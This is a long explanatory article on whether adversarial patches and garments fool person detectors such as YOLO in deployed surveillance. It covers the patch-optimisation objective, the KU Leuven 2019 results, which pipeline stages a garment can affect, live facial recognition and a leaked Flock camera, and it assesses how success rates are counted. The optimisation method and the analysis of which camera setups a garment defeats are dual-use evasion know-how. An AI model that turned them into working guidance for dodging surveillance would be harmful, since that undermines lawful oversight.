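# Do Adversarial Patches and Clothing Work Against Deployed Surveillance Systems?

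## What is an adversarial patch, and how does it hide a person from a detector?

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make an image-recognition model err when the pattern is in view. Researchers have stuck such patterns on road signs, printed them on glasses frames and, since 2019, held them in front of people's bodies so that automated cameras fail to detect a person. An adversarial garment is clothing with such a pattern printed on it or knitted into it. The evader is the person who wears the garment to avoid automated detection or recognition.

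*This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a typical demonstration. Koebler stood before a camera whose software drew a green box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared when he held up a shirt covered in blurry green and pink blobs, made by the artist Simon Weckert, and returned when he took the shirt away. The camera ran YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of openly available detectors, which Weckert had installed himself. Weckert made the shirt because Berlin police had put up object-recognition cameras at the Kottbusser Tor subway stop. He cannot tell whether it works on those cameras because the police will not disclose what software they run. Most of the argument about adversarial clothing is over whether designs that fool a detector in a demonstration also fool the ones in deployed systems.

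### From a video frame to a list of boxes

A person detector takes one frame and returns a list of detected objects. Each entry holds a class name such as "person" or "bus", the coordinates of a rectangle, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software usually uses this list to count people, follow them or raise an alarm, so it cannot do any of these for a person who never appears on the list.

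Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, produced the list with a single pass of a neural network. They divided the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and had each cell propose two boxes, 98 in all. Each box comes with a confidence, which they defined as

$$\text{confidence} = \Pr(\text{object}) \times \text{IOU}$$

Here Pr(object) is the probability that the box contains any object. IOU, short for "intersection over union", measures how well the proposed box fits the true one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In use there is no true box, so the network outputs a learned estimate of Pr(object) × IOU. The box's person score is this confidence multiplied by the probability that the object, if there is one, is a person. YOLOv2, which Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi described in *YOLO9000* (2016), proposes more than a thousand boxes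 per image. It gives each box an "objectness" score for whether anything is there and a separate set of class scores for what the thing is, and a patch can target either.

Nearly all of these candidate boxes are useless, and two filters remove them. One is the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a detection. Ultralytics' *Understand Object Detection*, a lesson from the company that publishes the current YOLO26 models, uses a street photograph of a bus and four people as an example. At the default threshold of 0.25, the detector returns five boxes, all correct. At 0.75 it returns four, because the person cut in half by the left edge of the picture scores only 0.65. At 0.10 it returns seven, and the two extra boxes are mistakes: a second box on the half-visible person and a mislabeled road sign.

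A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and whoever sets up the system chooses it. The surveillance prototype in *YOLO v3* (2022) used 0.6. An evader facing an unknown camera does not know its threshold, and so does not know how far the score has to fall. Ultralytics warns that the score serves to rank boxes, and that 0.88 on a bus does not mean an 88% chance of a bus.

The other filter, called non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. Several candidate boxes usually land on the same person, each shifted slightly from the next. The filter keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount (an IOU of 0.5 by default in Ultralytics' software), and then repeats this with the best remaining box. Some newer detectors can do without this step. *YOLO26* (2026), for example, describes a version whose network outputs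 one box per object directly. Because the filter always keeps the best box, lowering the score of the top box on a person is not enough to hide them. If a neighbouring candidate still scores above the threshold, the system draws a box.

In a hypothetical example, a pedestrian walks past a camera whose detection threshold is 0.25. The best candidate box on her body scores 0.89, so the system draws it. When she returns in a patterned shirt, the best candidate scores only 0.20, so the software discards it along with all the weaker ones, and no box appears. She is still visible to anyone watching the live video or the recording. TechSpot noted in August 2026 that a related pattern for cars and clothing does not stop a camera from recording, but interferes with the software behind it. An operator who lowered the threshold to 0.15 would get the woman's box back, but would also get some false alarms.

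### How the pattern comes about

Training a detector means adjusting the millions of numbers inside the network until it draws the right boxes on a fixed set of pictures. To compute a patch, the attacker keeps the network fixed and changes the picture instead. The attacker starts with a patch of random pixels, pastes it onto people in photographs, runs the detector and reads off the person score. Backpropagation, the calculus also used to train networks, is then used to work out which small colour change to each pixel in the patch would lower the score. The attacker makes those changes and repeats the process many times. Weckert described much the same process to Koebler: starting with a random pattern, altering it, checking how confident YOLO still is that it shows a person, and continuing to move away from "person".

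A pattern tuned to one photograph would fail in another taken from further away or in dimmer light. Each round of training therefore uses different people and randomly alters the patch before pasting it onto them. The patch is rotated slightly, resized, made brighter or darker, given more or less contrast, and overlaid with some noise. The attacker minimises the detector's average score over all these simulated conditions, a technique called expectation over transformation.

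Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, put most attacks of this type into one general form: an average "task loss", which is small when the detector fails, plus a "physical loss", which is small when the pattern would survive manufacture. With the terms that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used for a person detector, the objective reads

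$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_{k}\, s_k\big(t(x,p)\big)\Big] + \alpha\, L_{\text{nps}}(p) + \beta\, L_{\text{tv}}(p)$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $p$ is the pattern, a grid of coloured pixels, and $p^{*}$ is the finished one, the pattern for which the whole expression is smallest.
- $x$ is a photograph with people in it, $t$ is one random choice of rotation, size, lighting and noise, and $t(x,p)$ is the photograph after the attacker has pasted in the pattern under those conditions.
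- $s_k$ is the score of the $k$-th candidate box. The maximum over $k$ picks the highest, since one surviving box is enough to give the wearer away.
- $\mathbb{E}_{x,t}$ is the average over photographs and conditions.
- $L_{\text{nps}}$ and $L_{\text{tv}}$ are penalties for unprintable colours and for roughness, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each penalty counts.

The two penalties have simple definitions:

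$$L_{\text{nps}}(p) = \sum_{u \in p}\, \min_{c \in C} |u - c| \qquad\quad L_{\text{tv}}(p) = \sum_{m,n} \sqrt{(p_{m+1,n}-p_{m,n})^2 + (p_{m,n+1}-p_{m,n})^2}$$

The printability term, or "non-printability score", takes each pixel colour $u$, finds the nearest colour $c$ in the set $C$ that a printer can produce, and adds up the distances. The smoothness term, or "total variation", compares the pixel in row $m$ and column $n$ with its neighbours in the next row and the next column. It is low when colours change gradually, which matters because printing loses fine detail. Without these two constraints, a pattern could use any colour and any speckle, and could lower the detector's score further on a screen than a printable one can. Thys and colleagues found workable values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trial.

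Later work keeps the same basic method but changes parts of it. The University of Maryland's *Invisibility cloak*, a pullover aimed at YOLOv2, was made with a variant that lowers the objectness of every candidate box instead of only the highest. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) adds terms that displace the boxes and disrupt the removal of duplicates. *AdvTiles* (2026) simulates conditions by rendering the clothed body in three dimensions, with varying viewpoints, distances, lighting and backgrounds.

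### The KU Leuven experiment of 2019

The experiment that opened this line of work dates from April 2019 and attacked YOLOv2, a detector from 2016. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) and other recent papers trace the field back to it, and the popular picture of the "invisibility" patch largely comes from it.

Earlier physical attacks on detectors targeted stop signs, which all have the same shape and nearly the same colour. People vary in build, clothing, skin colour and pose, may turn their backs, and have no fixed spot for a sticker. To handle this variation, Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé, at the Belgian university KU Leuven, trained their patch on many photographs of pedestrians from the public Inria dataset. They ran YOLOv2 on the photographs, placed the patch at the centre of every box it drew around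 a person, and optimised the patch as described above, with rotations of up to 20 degrees either way. The printed result was a board of about 40 by 40 centimetres that a person holds in front of the body.

Thys and colleagues compared three versions of the score to minimise: the objectness score alone, the "person" class score alone, and the product of the two. As controls they used the untouched pictures and a patch of random noise. The table gives recall, the share of people the detector still found, at a threshold of 0.4, which they chose as a reasonable setting for the unpatched pictures. The workshop version of their paper lists each patch's average precision, a single figure that summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds.

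| Patch on each person | Average precision | Recall at threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise | 94.02% | 87.14% |
| Computed to lower the class score | 82.08% | 77.58% |
| Computed to lower objectness × class | 42.8% | 39.31% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 25.53% | 26.46% |

The best patch removed about 74 of every 100 detections, so about one person in four was still detected. A patch of noise removed 13, which suggests that covering part of the body accounts for a little of the effect and the computed pattern for most of it.

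Attacking the class score did so badly because it tended to change the label from "person" to something else without removing the detection. One of the patches that involved the class score came out looking like a teddy bear to both people and the detector, which had learned teddy bears from its training pictures. According to the paper, such a patch would transfer less well to a model trained on pictures without that class. Lowering objectness avoids this problem because it weakens the detector's evidence that any object is there.

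These percentages all come from patches that the team pasted into photographs by software, using the same random changes as in the optimisation. The baseline is 100% by construction because the detector's own boxes served as the correct answers. The team also filmed people holding the printed board and judged by eye that it seemed to work quite well, but they gave no counts. The board's position mattered a good deal, and most failures in the photographs also came when the patch was off-centre.

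The researchers reported that their patches "do not transfer well to completely different architectures like Faster R-CNN", a design that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. They suggested that security systems with detectors similar to YOLOv2 might be vulnerable, but they tested no such system. They also predicted that a T-shirt print could make its wearer "virtually invisible" to automatic cameras "using the YOLO detector", a condition that retellings tend to omit.

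The T-shirts followed soon after, and then clothing covered in the pattern. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes the usual method for whole garments, which is to design a repeating patch, print it across cloth, and sew the cloth into clothes. Some of the pattern then faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns.

### What the attacker knows about the target

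The KU Leuven team had the complete detector on their own computers, which their method requires because it calculates backwards through every layer of the network. An attack that uses access to the model's internals is called a white-box attack, and one made without that access is a black-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, treats the two separately, and CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* describes the black-box attacker as having only limited access to the system. Limited access can still be useful if the attacker can submit images and read back scores, but someone walking past a police camera normally cannot do that.

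The evader can compute the pattern on a surrogate model, an accessible model used in place of the unknown target, and hope that it works on the target too. Success against a model other than the one the pattern was computed on is called transfer. For Weckert's shirt, the surrogate is YOLO and the target is the software at Kottbusser Tor. Weckert says he cannot promise that the pattern will transfer from one to the other.

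Papers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack works. *AdvTiles*, for example, reports an average of 86.2% across several detectors. Papers define trials and success differently, so their rates may not be comparable.

### Hiding a body and hiding a face

Used as an object detector, YOLO draws a box around a person but does not identify them. Press coverage often presents this clothing as a defence against face recognition, which is a different task. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* opened in July 2026 with the claim that the right garment makes its wearer invisible to "AI face recognition software". Digital Trends' *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don't expect an invisibility cloak* began with shirts that confuse facial recognition, then described knitwear by the Italian label Cap_able that, according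 to the company, versions of YOLO have misclassified as animals.

Face recognition compares a face in the picture with stored faces and returns an identity. Nguyen and colleagues define an attack on detection as successful when the model outputs anything other than "person", and an attack on identification as successful when it outputs anyone other than the right person. In 2016, according to Computerworld, researchers printed patterns on spectacle frames that let the wearer escape recognition or pass for somebody else. The design does nothing to stop a detector from boxing the wearer's body. The KU Leuven board covers the torso but leaves the face bare, so it doesn't prevent face recognition.

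Some clothing targets face detection. The Faception shirts by the label Urban Privacy are printed with many faces, which give software that searches for faces more false candidates to sort through. This is a different method from lowering a detector's person score. Digital Trends correctly warns later in its article that a test against one object detector cannot prove that a garment will defeat facial recognition in public. When a detector misses a body, whether the face also goes undetected depends on the system's design, particularly whether it looks for faces only inside person boxes or across the whole frame.

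## Which part of a surveillance system does a garment attack?

A patterned shirt interferes with one step of a surveillance system, in which software decides whether part of a picture contains a person. The camera has already taken the picture, and a missed detection matters only if later stages depend on that detector. If they use the whole picture or a different detector, the wearer gains little or nothing.

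The surveillance pipeline runs from the camera through detection, tracking, recognition and search to a human viewer. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026), a review of research on attacking this pipeline, describes person detection as often the first stage of an automated system and notes that a detector "may trigger recording or alerting". Whether it does depends on how the system is configured, so two cameras that run the same detector can differ in what a detection triggers.

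### The pipeline, stage by stage

Few systems have every stage in the table, and the order varies. The middle column covers the case where a pattern on the torso succeeds in making the person detector miss the wearer.

| Stage | What a torso pattern can affect | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Motion trigger (starts the recording or the analysis) | Nothing, if the trigger responds to changing pixels or body heat; a lot, if the trigger is itself a person detector | The movement and warmth of the body |
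| Capture | Nothing: the pattern appears in the picture like any other print | The wearer's face, build, companions, and the time and place |
| Person or vehicle detection | The wearer's score, and so the wearer's box | Boxes on other people and on vehicles |
| Tracking (links boxes in successive frames into one person's path) | Gaps in the path, or no path at all | Any frames in which the box survives |
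| Face detection | The face, but only if the software searches for faces inside person boxes | A face search that covers the whole frame |
| Face matching | Nothing, once the software has found the face | The comparison with stored faces |
| Attribute indexing (stores searchable descriptions, such as "red jacket") | The wearer's entry, if the software describes only what is in person boxes | Descriptions computed from the whole picture |
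| Storage | The recording itself, if the system records only when it detects a person | Continuous and motion-triggered recordings |
| Alert | Any alert whose rule requires a person box | Alerts from faces, number plates, door contacts or plain motion |
| Human review | Whether anything prompts the reviewer to look | Everything the reviewer sees, including the shirt |

A simple motion trigger compares each frame with the one before and fires when enough pixels have changed. Someone in a patterned shirt changes about as many pixels as someone in a plain one, so the pattern doesn't help the wearer avoid setting it off. But headlights and moving branches also set off the trigger, and to reduce these false alarms, an operator may require a person detector to fire too before the system records or notifies anyone. One missed detection can then prevent the recording, the notification and any later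 steps that depend on them.

Detection errors usually carry over to tracking because in the common design, called tracking-by-detection, the tracker takes the detector's boxes as input. Most trackers can bridge a few frames with missing boxes. According to Dela Cruz and colleagues, missed detections can suppress an alarm, while a corrupted tracker can swap two people's identities or continue a false path. They also describe attacks that flood the operator with boxes around people who aren't there. Clothing designed to hide its wearer tries to cause missed detections.

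For faces, the question from the end of the previous section (does the software search inside person boxes or across the whole frame?) can be put as simple arithmetic. If the software searches only inside person boxes, then

$$\Pr(\text{match}) = \Pr(\text{person box}) \times \Pr(\text{match} \mid \text{person box})$$

Suppose a person detector normally boxes 95 of every 100 people, a garment cuts this to 25, and the face stage correctly matches 90% of the people passed to it. The garment then reduces the share of people matched from 85.5% to 22.5%. If the face detector searches the whole frame instead of only inside those boxes, the person detector no longer affects the result, and the share is 90% with or without the garment.

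### Live facial recognition

In live facial recognition, police film passers-by and compare their faces with a watchlist of wanted people in real time. London's Metropolitan Police have mostly run it from vans. Computer Weekly reports that the force plans to mount cameras on lampposts and other street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a railway pilot, describes how a deployment works. Beforehand, an authorising officer approves it and staff select a watchlist, typically of several hundred to a few thousand entries. The system scans the faces of people who pass the camera and compares each face with the watchlist if the image is good enough. If it finds a possible match, it alerts a trained member of staff and shows them the scanned image beside the watchlist image. That person decides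 whether to approach the passer-by, and the force does not allow any action on an alert alone.

Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026), which covers deployments at British ports, describes a camera that can recognise faces reliably only inside a "zone of recognition" smaller than its field of view. A setting called "faces per frame" limits how many faces the software analyses in each video frame. The software turns each face into a biometric template, a digital representation of its features, and compares it with the templates made from the watchlist. The campaign group Big Brother Watch explains that this comparison produces a numerical similarity score, and that the police set the threshold above which the software flags a match. This threshold is separate from a person detector's confidence threshold, so lowering a body's "person" score does not change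 the similarity between two faces.

The steps British Transport Police list for facial recognition start with the face and don't include detecting a body. A Metropolitan Police leaflet gives the same order. The system receives the camera stream, scans faces and compares them with the watchlist. A supplier could still add a person detector before the face search, perhaps to save computing time, and a torso pattern that hid the wearer from the detector might then block the face search too. Without that detector, the pattern is outside the part of the image that the software compares.

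Live facial recognition misses people mostly because of problems with the face or the view of it. Immigration Enforcement lists head coverings, smoking, eating and looking down, along with dim light, glare, rain and mist. British Transport Police add crowding, which can increase both missed matches and false alerts. To measure the misses, staff can put colleagues on a test list, called a "Blue Watchlist", and send them through the zone among the public. If the system correctly alerts on nine out of ten, its true recognition rate is 90%. A force could measure the effect of an adversarial garment in the same way by dressing some of those colleagues in one.

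In PBS's *What if our clothes could disrupt surveillance cameras*, the presenter describes clothes that trick facial recognition software into labelling a person as a giraffe or a zebra. A watchlist system cannot return those labels, because it only scores a face against the faces on its list. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater" because nobody has tested it seriously. His complaint is fair, but a torso pattern has a more basic problem, which is that it does not target face matching.

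### Video analytics that depend on the person box

General video analytics software checks camera feeds for events, such as a person entering a closed yard or a queue growing too long. An evader has the most to gain against this software because it often defines events by the boxes a detector draws around people.

A hypothetical warehouse has a system that alerts a guard when a person box enters the yard after 10 pm. A man in an adversarial jacket crosses the yard at 2:14 am, and his highest-scoring candidate box stays below the confidence threshold throughout. The tracker has no box from which to start a path, and the rule that alerts the guard is never triggered. If the system also builds its search index from person boxes, a search the next morning for people in the yard overnight returns nothing for 2:14.

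Several ordinary changes to the warehouse's security would counter the jacket. A contact sensor on the gate or a rule triggered by any motion would raise an alarm, although foxes would also set off the motion rule. A guard watching the screen would see the man. If the recorder runs continuously, it would save video of the crossing even if the software didn't detect him.

If a camera can turn and zoom, a garment may also affect where it points. *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*, by Schneier, quotes a report from the news site 404 Media on Condor, a line of such cameras from the American company Flock Safety. Flock designed them to record and follow people, and customers can set them to zoom in on faces automatically. If the zoom relies on a person detector, a missed detection could leave the camera on its wide view, with the wearer's face only a few pixels across. A pattern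 on the torso would then spoil a later face search without covering the face. The pattern has no such effect if the camera aims by motion or with a face detector, or if an operator steers it by hand.

Evading the person detector may not keep someone out of an attribute search, which looks for people by description. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that police have searched Flock's system for descriptions such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". A person the detector missed is left out of such a search only if the index is limited to descriptions of detected people, and some search methods use the whole image.

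It is harder to establish how common the dependent design is among products on sale. Dela Cruz and colleagues reviewed research papers, in which detection commonly feeds tracking and alerts, but did not examine particular vendors' settings. Finding out whether one missed box prevents an alert in a particular product requires its technical documentation or a test of the installed system.

### Footage kept for later search

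Many cameras only record, and any search of the footage happens later. The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes retrospective facial recognition as a tool that police use after an event, as part of a criminal investigation. The Metropolitan Police divide their retrospective system into nine stages. The software first converts a library of reference pictures into templates. An approved user then submits an image of the person to be identified, and in the third stage the system looks for a face in that image.

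By that point an officer has already chosen the image. It doesn't matter whether a person detector on the original camera detected anyone, since the officer may have found the frame from a witness's account or by watching the recording. The garment can still make the frame harder to find. Without an index entry, the officer needs a rough time and place and may have to watch hours of video. This may be enough protection for a minor offence that nobody reported, because nobody will spend hours searching. It is poor protection against an investigator who knows when and where to look.

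Stored footage also gives the operator more than one attempt to detect the wearer. If a detector missed the wearer at a threshold of 0.25, the operator can rerun it at 0.10 or run a different model on the same recording, including one the vendor released after the footage was taken. According to Immigration Enforcement's policy, each facial recognition algorithm has its own template format, so changing algorithms requires generating new templates from the original images. An agency that has kept those images can do this repeatedly.

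How long the wearer remains exposed depends on how long the footage is kept. In OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says that cities control how long his company's system stores their data. According to the British government's public guide, also called *Police use of facial recognition*, live facial recognition blurs the face of anyone not on the watchlist and deletes their biometric data immediately. Someone who passes without an alert should therefore leave no template in that system, though an ordinary security camera on the same street may keep its own recording.

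The exception is a system that starts recording only when it detects a person. If it misses someone, there may be no footage for a later model to analyze. This design makes sense for cameras with limited battery or storage. It is the best case for the evader, who can't tell from the street whether a camera works this way or records all day.

### Inside a Flock camera

Outsiders rarely get to see which of these designs a commercial camera follows, but in September 2026 a group of hackers provided a partial view of one. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026), an article 404 Media produced with WIRED, reports that the group tore down a Flock camera above a roadway and copied nearly all its data. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the group, which calls itself stegan0gram, gave the files to 404 Media and to the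 nonprofit Distributed Denial of Secrets, which passed them on to WIRED, and that the two outlets analysed them together.

Flock's main product photographs passing vehicles so police can search for them by number plate. One recovered camera has a processor similar to that of a midrange smartphone and runs about 20 apps that Flock built. According to The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), these handle tasks such as detecting motion, taking pictures, uploading data and receiving updates. When something moves into view, the camera takes a burst of still pictures, with different exposures for the plate and the wider scene. Software on the device then scans the pictures and extracts the parts it identifies as relevant.

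TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) gives the fullest figures. Logs covering about 21 days recorded roughly 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles, an average of about 32 each. A typical vehicle produced about 28 images, and some produced more than 100. The camera uploaded selected crops over a cellular connection, and Flock's servers appeared to read the plates and identify vehicle characteristics. The device also held 27,321 silent video clips of one or two seconds each.

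Other outlets have repeated some of these numbers less precisely. The Blaze reports that the camera takes 28 to 100 photos whenever something moves into view, and The New Republic's *Hacked Data Shows What Flock Cameras Really Record* refers to "millions of images". TechSpot's counts are for vehicles passing one camera above one road, so they do not show how many pictures a pedestrian would trigger.

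The software also "explicitly detects people", according to the joint analysis quoted in The Blaze. It records each person's position in the image and a confidence score, the kind of entry an adversarial garment is meant to remove. Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera* reports that WIRED ran the recovered detection models outside the camera, on test footage, and that they picked out a person in a selfie. However, TechSpot reports that tests on the recovered clips found people in only 11 videos, all of them riding motorcycles. The investigators found no evidence of active facial recognition.

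An adversarial jacket would do little to hide a motorcyclist from a camera that detects vehicles and plates. The motorcycle triggers the camera, the vehicle and plate detectors respond to the motorcycle, and the rider appears in the image whether or not the jacket works. At most, the software would log the motorcycle but not the person.

For a pedestrian, which part of the system a garment attacks depends on what the software does after it draws a box around a person. Press accounts describe only the box's position and confidence. If the box triggers the camera to crop and upload a picture, a missed pedestrian never reaches Flock's servers, and police who search the system won't find them. If motion or a passing car is enough to trigger an upload, the picture reaches the servers anyway, and the software there may still detect the person. Even without an upload, the picture might remain on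 the camera. Flock had said that images stay on its cameras only briefly after upload, which TechSpot considers hard to reconcile with the recovered footage. But TechSpot also reports that the camera ran out of space and logged over 27,000 failures to save a full-size picture, so it lost some pictures for reasons unrelated to clothing.

The logs and clips also show that printed designs unintentionally caused false detections on a deployed camera. The plate detector sometimes detected bumper stickers and other graphics as number plates, and in one clip it cropped an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. In this pipeline, each added detection marks another part of the picture for attention.

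Flock replied that removing its cameras is illegal, that it had received no report through its vulnerability programme, and that it lacked the detail to assess the claims. The camera receives software updates, so other Flock cameras may already run different models from the ones stegan0gram copied.

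## What do laboratory success rates measure?

The same footage can yield very different attack success rates, depending on how the researchers count.

### One walk, several success rates

In an invented example, a woman in an adversarial garment walks past a camera that records 100 frames. The detector's highest-scoring box on her scores below 0.25 in 40 frames, between 0.25 and 0.5 in 30, and above 0.5 in 30. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector misses her in 70 frames, so the garment's success rate is 70%. At a threshold of 0.25, it is 40%. If success means going undetected for the whole walk, the rate is zero at either threshold.

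She then repeats the walk in plain clothes. In 10 frames a lamp post hides most of her and the detector scores her below 0.25 anyway, while in the other 90 it scores her above 0.5. The garment deserves no credit for those 10 misses, and researchers correct for them in two ways. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, subtract the failure rate without the patch from the rate with it, and call the difference "attack gain". Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, divide instead:

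$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and $M$ is the evaluator's chosen measure of the detector's performance, taken with and without the attack. Here $M$ can be the number of frames in which the detector finds the woman.

| How success is counted | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames missed | 70% | 40% |
| Same, minus misses in plain clothes | 60 points | 30 points |
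| Share of the 90 normally detected frames that the garment removed | 67% | 33% |
| Whole walk unseen | 0% | 0% |

Published confidence thresholds vary. *DynamicPAE* (2024) counts an attack as successful when the target's confidence falls below 0.5, while Thys and colleagues measured recall at 0.4. A patch that lowers the score to 0.45 succeeds only by the first standard. *DynamicPAE* also reports a result under a stricter test that keeps every box scoring at least 0.01.

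A success rate also depends on whether it counts frames or people. Suppose ten people each walk past a camera in the garment and the detector misses the wearer in 70% of all frames. It may have missed seven people completely and detected the other three in every frame. Or it may have detected all ten in 30% of their frames, which would expose all ten if a single detection raises an alarm.

### When a boxed person counts as missed

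The evaluator also has to decide when a box counts as finding the person. The usual rule requires an IOU of at least 0.5 between the detector's box and the true one. If a patch shrinks the detector's box to the wearer's head and chest, so that it fills 40% of the true box, the IOU is 0.4. The test records a miss, although the software has drawn a box labelled "person" on the wearer.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which average precision drops almost to zero even though every person still has at least one box. In some of them, the patch has split one good box into several overlapping pieces, none of which meets the 0.5 rule. This lowers average precision both by removing a correct detection and by adding several false ones. Cao and colleagues, who study self-driving cars, point out that a car would still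 brake if the box covered only part of a pedestrian. An intrusion alarm that responds to any person box would also still go off.

Of the nine earlier patch methods they list, eight were evaluated by mean average precision, five of them by that alone. This measure has variants. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) averages over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so a slightly misplaced box counts as correct under the looser requirements and wrong under the stricter ones. It also applies the patch with a probability of 50%, whereas Thys and colleagues patched everyone the detector had found. The two papers' average precisions therefore can't be compared directly. Lian and colleagues favour recall for physical attacks. Recall isn't lowered by extra boxes, but it still depends on the overlap rule.

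Cao and colleagues propose a different test, in which a person counts as hidden only if none of the detector's boxes touch the box marking their actual position. But they count a whole image as a success if it contains at least one hidden person, which makes the test easier to pass in a crowd. For patches made with an earlier method, T-SEA, and each tested on the detector it was computed on, the new test lowers the success rate against YOLOv2 from 73.26% to 67.18% but raises it against Faster R-CNN from 38.69% to 42.69%. Requiring no contact may also be too strict for surveillance, since a companion's overlapping box would cancel a success even if the software had counted one person instead of two.

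### How much the scene matters

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, measured how often a detector fails with no patch present. They used the KU Leuven method to compute three patches that hide a vase from YOLOv2, and stuck each two-inch print on a clear plastic sheet between the camera and a green vase. They recorded 500 frames in each of 20 conditions, varying the vase's distance from the sheet, the light bulb and the sideways alignment. For comparison, they tried a square of white copy paper.

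With the vase one inch behind the sheet under an LED bulb, the detector missed it in all 500 frames without any patch. A useless patch that changed nothing would have scored 100% there. The white paper actually helped the detector, which then found the vase every time. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero therefore score each patch by how many detections it removes:

$$S(P,E) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{f_{\emptyset,e} - f_{P,e}}{n}$$

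Here $E$ is the set of conditions, $n$ is the number of frames in each, and $f_{\emptyset,e}$ and $f_{P,e}$ are the detections in condition $e$ without and with patch $P$. A perfect patch against a perfect detector scores 1, and a patch that increases detections scores below zero. The best patch scored 0.536. Plain paper scored 0.241, higher than one of the computed patches, which scored 0.135.

Small changes to the scene had large effects on detection. With the best patch centred and the vase five inches behind the sheet, the detector found the vase in 20 of 500 frames under a halogen bulb and in all 500 under the LED. At ten inches under the LED, it found the vase in 27 frames with the patch centred and in all 500 with the alignment slightly off.

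The 500 frames recorded for each combination of patch and condition amount to little more than one trial, because successive frames of a still scene are nearly identical. In 53 of the 80 combinations, the detector recorded either exactly 500 detections or none. The vase is also an imperfect stand-in for a pedestrian. At longer distances, the paper square hid most of the vase from the camera, which probably explains much of the effect at those distances.

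The average success rate also depends on the mix of views tested. Yuan and Zhang stuck printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each from about 300 positions. They attacked a model that names the object in a picture, not a person detector. The patches succeeded in 62.57% of pictures taken from within a metre and nearly face-on, but in 0.19% of those taken from within a metre and more than 45 degrees to the side.

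The usual digital check warps a flat image of the patch and pastes it into a picture. For those oblique views, it predicted a success rate of 59.85%. Across all the pictures, it predicted 51.72%, while the true rate was 45.26%. The overall gap is this small only because the check underestimated success in several other groups of views, which partly cancelled its error at steep angles. A researcher who photographed mostly from the front would report a much higher success rate than one who walked around the object.

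Success rates in digital tests also depend on which changes the researchers simulate. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre rebuilt a published attack on traffic-sign recognition. The original paper reported 77.53% success across simulated changes in viewpoint and lighting, and the rebuilt version reached 75.37%. With a different set of simulated changes, its success averaged 54.97%. They suspect that the attack partly overfits, meaning it works best under the conditions its designers optimised it for. On a real stop sign in their laboratory, a small adjustment of the camera's angle and direction changed whether the printed patch worked.

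### How few people have worn these patterns

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, asked who had worn the patterns in published tests, but did not dispute the digital results. The five authors, from law, engineering, human rights and industry, reviewed seven papers on patches, clothing, caps and eyewear, with particular attention to widely publicized work.

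| Item | People in the physical test | Details given about them |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (Thys and colleagues) | Unknown | None |
| Cap | 1 | None |
| Cap | 10 | Age, gender |
| T-shirt | 5 | Gender |
| T-shirt | 1 | None |
| Eyewear | 3 | Age, gender, race |
| Eyewear | 5 | None |

The six papers with known numbers had 25 test subjects in total. Albert and colleagues wrote to researchers whose papers didn't make clear who was tested, and found that they had often tested on themselves, friends or colleagues. In the clothing tests, the wearer's height and weight and the way the garment was worn rarely varied. Some studies used a wide range of settings but only one or two people. The "invisibility cloak", which *The New Yorker* covered at length, was tested on one wearer.

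Even a perfect result on a few wearers establishes little about a garment's true success rate. If a garment hides all $n$ randomly chosen wearers, the lowest true success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is $0.05^{1/n}$. For ten wearers this is 74%, so the garment might fail about one person in four. For five wearers it is 55%, and for one wearer 5%. Friends and colleagues are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

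Albert and colleagues also object that researchers substitute digital tests for physical ones. Thys and colleagues, for instance, did not say who took part in their filmed test or how they controlled it. None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval. The makers of a cap that shone infrared light at the wearer's face wrote that they had kept the number of volunteers small because of possible medical risks.

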